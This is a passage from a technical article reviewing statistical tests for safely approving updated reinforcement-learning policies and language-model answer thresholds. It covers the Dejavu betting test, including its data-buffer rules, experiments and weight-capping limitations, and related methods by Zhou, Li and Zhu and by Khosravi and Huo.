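The mean importance weight is still 1 after 50 steps, but it comes almost entirely from rare trajectories that most logs do not contain. To keep the mean square near 6 over 1000 steps, the candidate policy could give its most likely action a probability of at most 0.521. Long trajectories therefore require either very small policy updates or very large samples.

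*Per-decision importance sampling* reduces the problem when costs arise throughout a trajectory. It multiplies each step's cost only by the probability ratios up to that step, because later actions cannot affect that cost. Early costs therefore have moderate weights. If the operator also discounts later costs, the largest weights have less influence on the estimate.

### The Dejavu test

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) combines per-decision weights with a betting bound in an algorithm called Dejavu. The algorithm trains each candidate policy in a simulator, tests it on trajectories collected by the deployed policy, and deploys it if an upper bound on its expected cost is below a limit $\ell$. The test uses only real trajectories, so it remains valid even if the simulator is wrong. However, a poor simulator produces candidates whose expected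 cost is closer to the limit, and these take longer to pass or never pass.

Let $c_t$ be the cost at step $t$, between 0 and 1, and $\rho_t$ the product of the probability ratios up to that step. The statistic for one trajectory is

$$X=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\min(\rho_t,\rho_{\max})\,c_t,$$

where $\gamma<1$ is the discount factor, $H$ the number of recorded steps and $\rho_{\max}$ a cap on the weights. The cap confines $X$ to the range from 0 to $w=\rho_{\max}(1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$. Costs after step $H$ can add at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$, and the test subtracts this amount from the limit, which leaves $\ell'$.

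Dejavu then runs a betting test against $\ell'$. A bet of $\lambda_i$ on trajectory $i$ multiplies the gambler's wealth by $1+\lambda_i(\ell'-X_i)/w$, and Dejavu approves the candidate once the wealth reaches the reciprocal of the test's error probability. It checks the wealth after every chunk of 32 or 64 trajectories and may stop at any check.

Such a test can need a lot of data even for a harmless candidate. In one experiment, the cap is $e\approx2.72$, the discount factor is 0.99 and a trajectory has 1000 steps, so $X$ can reach 272 while the limit is 5. With the largest bet that Dejavu permits, a trajectory without any cost raises the wealth by less than 1 percent. The first test, which has an error probability of about 0.019, therefore needs about 425 such trajectories to pass. If the average weighted cost is 4, a lower bound proved by Tangri and Calliess implies that the expected number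 is at least 2,100, which is more than the 1,024 new trajectories that a single test may collect.

Dejavu also estimates an upper limit on how fast the wealth can grow, and it ends the test early and rejects the candidate if the remaining trajectories are unlikely to be enough for approval. A mistake here only means rejecting a good candidate, so it does not count toward the safety budget.

### When Dejavu keeps its data and when it empties the buffer

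Dejavu stores the test trajectories in a buffer. After rejecting a candidate, it keeps the buffer, tests the next candidate on it, and collects more data only if that candidate does not pass on the buffered data. After approving a candidate, it empties the buffer. While a policy is deployed, its trajectories and the detailed test results must not influence how candidates are trained or chosen.

Under these rules, the buffer is again an ordinary independent sample for each candidate tested. All its trajectories come from one policy, which was fixed before the first was collected. The candidates depend only on the simulator and on data from before that policy's deployment, so one could list in advance the sequence of candidates that would follow repeated refusals.

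The operator may plan to make each further candidate more cautious, because that plan does not depend on the recorded costs. But an engineer who looks at the costs to see why a candidate failed and then adjusts the next one breaks the rule. After the next approval, the old trajectories can be used for any purpose, such as correcting the simulator.

If Dejavu kept the buffer after an approval, the next candidate would descend from a policy selected using those trajectories, as in Daedalus2. Training in a simulator would not prevent this dependence, since the training starts from the approved policy. The correction for Daedalus2, which counts the possible records of approvals and refusals, has limited benefit over a long sequence because it grows in proportion to the amount of data. With batches of equal size and an error probability of 0.05, the radius would never fall much below half the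 radius for one fresh batch.

Dejavu divides a total error probability of 0.075 among the periods between approvals, in shares that shrink over time. When a candidate is approved, its test's share passes to the next period, following a procedure that Tian and Ramdas published in 2021. Within a period, the budget covers every test that could take place, including those that never do. This closes the gap that Daedalus leaves by keeping its test data after refusing a candidate. The initial policy has a separate allowance of 0.025, so under the stated assumptions the probability that the system ever runs an unsafe policy is at most 0.10, however many updates follow.

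### Three simulated tasks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, each with 20 random seeds. In the first, a simulated running robot earns reward for speed but incurs a cost above 3.21 meters per second. In the second, a robot navigates to a goal among 16 hazard regions. The third, IcyLake, is a grid of 16 tiles with costs for stepping on ice. The "real" environment was also a simulation, but it had stronger motors or more slippery ground than the training simulation, so candidates looked safer in training than they were.

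They compared Dejavu with three other methods:

- The 2015 method of Thomas and colleagues was safe, but its policies hardly improved.
- Constrained policy optimization (CPO), a 2017 algorithm that learns directly in the real environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies above the cost limit.
- SPiDR, a 2025 method, trains in simulation with a penalty wherever different versions of the simulator disagree, and deploys every policy without a test. It stayed within the limits but earned less than Dejavu.

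Dejavu stayed within its error limit in all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. However, 20 seeds are too few to confirm that the true error rate is at most 10 percent. Even if none of the 20 runs had contained an unsafe policy, the true rate could be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence.

The comparison with the 2015 method does not isolate the effect of the betting bound, because that method also had to learn from a few dozen real trajectories per round, while Dejavu had millions of simulated steps. The experiment also did not include a version of Dejavu without the test, so it does not show how many unsafe candidates the test stopped. Dejavu has one practical advantage over SPiDR, whose penalty had to be tuned with trial runs in the real environment. Those runs can deploy the unsafe policies that a safety method should block.

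### The cap hides cost

Capping is unsafe in a test of cost, so the theorem behind the 0.10 guarantee assumes that no weight reaches the cap. Tangri and Calliess discourage large weights by penalizing candidates that differ strongly from the deployed policy. Uncapped weights average 1, but the mean they report with the cap was below 1 in all three tasks, so the assumption failed in each.

They also prove that the hidden cost is at most the discounted sum of the missing weight. The last column of the table gives this bound, assuming the same share of the weight is missing at every step.

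| Task | Cost limit | Mean weight after capping | Largest possible hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 5 | 0.80 | 20 |
| Navigation | 8 | 0.92 | 8 |
| IcyLake | 1.4 | 0.98 | 1.3 |

These figures are probably too high, because early steps lose less weight and count for more. The bound also assumes the maximum cost wherever weight is missing, whereas a policy at the cost limit for the running robot incurs only about a twentieth of that per step. But the trajectories with the largest weights are those in which the candidate's preferred actions occurred most often. If these actions cause new harm, the cap removes weight from the trajectories that show it. The measured costs suggest that this effect was small in the experiments, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

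Weighting the absence of cost instead, as the earlier tests of harm did, would make the error conservative, but it would also add the full bound on the hidden cost to every estimate. If that bound were anywhere near 20, no candidate for the running robot could pass a limit of 5.

Capping the ratio at each step would be worse than capping the product of the ratios. With a cap of 1 per step, the estimated cost cannot exceed the cost of the policy in service, so the test misses any cost the candidate adds.

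In IcyLake, with 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula would subtract 36.6 from a limit of 1.4 to allow for later costs, so no policy could pass. The experiment presumably counts no cost after an episode ends.

Tangri and Calliess name the amount of data as Dejavu's main limitation. They also assume that trajectories are independent, that starting situations come from a fixed distribution, and that conditions don't change. But many systems run continuously without resets, in environments that change over time.

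### Planning updates when deployments leave the data unchanged

*Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) considers an operator who fixes a schedule of updates before training any of the candidates. An update is unsafe if the new policy has a lower value than the one it replaces. The method uses past training runs to estimate the gain from each possible update and the probability that it is unsafe. It then chooses the schedule with the highest expected value among those whose expected number of unsafe updates is at most $\epsilon$. By Markov's inequality, the probability of at least one unsafe update is also at most $\epsilon$.

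The analysis assumes that deployments do not affect the data used to train later candidates. This is reasonable if the data come from a separate randomized trial, and one experiment uses records from the International Stroke Trial. In an approval loop, a deployed policy may stop trying some action, which leaves less data about that action for training later candidates. Past training runs would then no longer predict the risk of a switch, because that risk would depend on the schedule.

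Even without this feedback, the schedule meets the budget only in terms of estimated risk, and Zhou, Li and Zhu acknowledge that the true risk can be higher.

### When outcomes appear only if the system acts

A system that may decline to act raises another problem for reuse. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers a language model that an organization keeps updating on its own data. For each question, the model drafts an answer with a confidence score, and an automatic checker determines whether the answer is correct. The operator wants to release only answers with scores high enough to keep the error rate among released answers below a limit.

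The method runs one betting test for each of 15 possible confidence thresholds. A correct answer that meets a threshold raises that test's wealth, and a wrong one lowers it. The system releases answers according to the most permissive threshold whose test has passed. Since the bets are predictable, updates to the model may depend on all earlier results.

The main version checks every draft, including those the system withholds, so no outcomes are missing. If the checker runs only on released answers, the guarantee still holds, but the tests for more permissive thresholds get no data and can never pass. A system that starts without any approved threshold would release nothing and therefore collect no data. Khosravi and Huo propose checking a random share of all drafts instead. If the share is one in ten, an approval takes up to about ten times as long.

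This works because checking a withheld answer harms nobody. But the outcome of giving a drug or making a driving maneuver is known only afterward, so collecting the missing data would require taking actions that no test has approved.

The method also uses old data to approve later versions of the model. A threshold that has passed stays approved after further updates, which is safe only if later versions are at least as reliable at that threshold as earlier ones. If this is doubtful, a second version of the method revokes all approvals at preset times and restarts the tests. Each restart uses up roughly 100 to 400 rounds.
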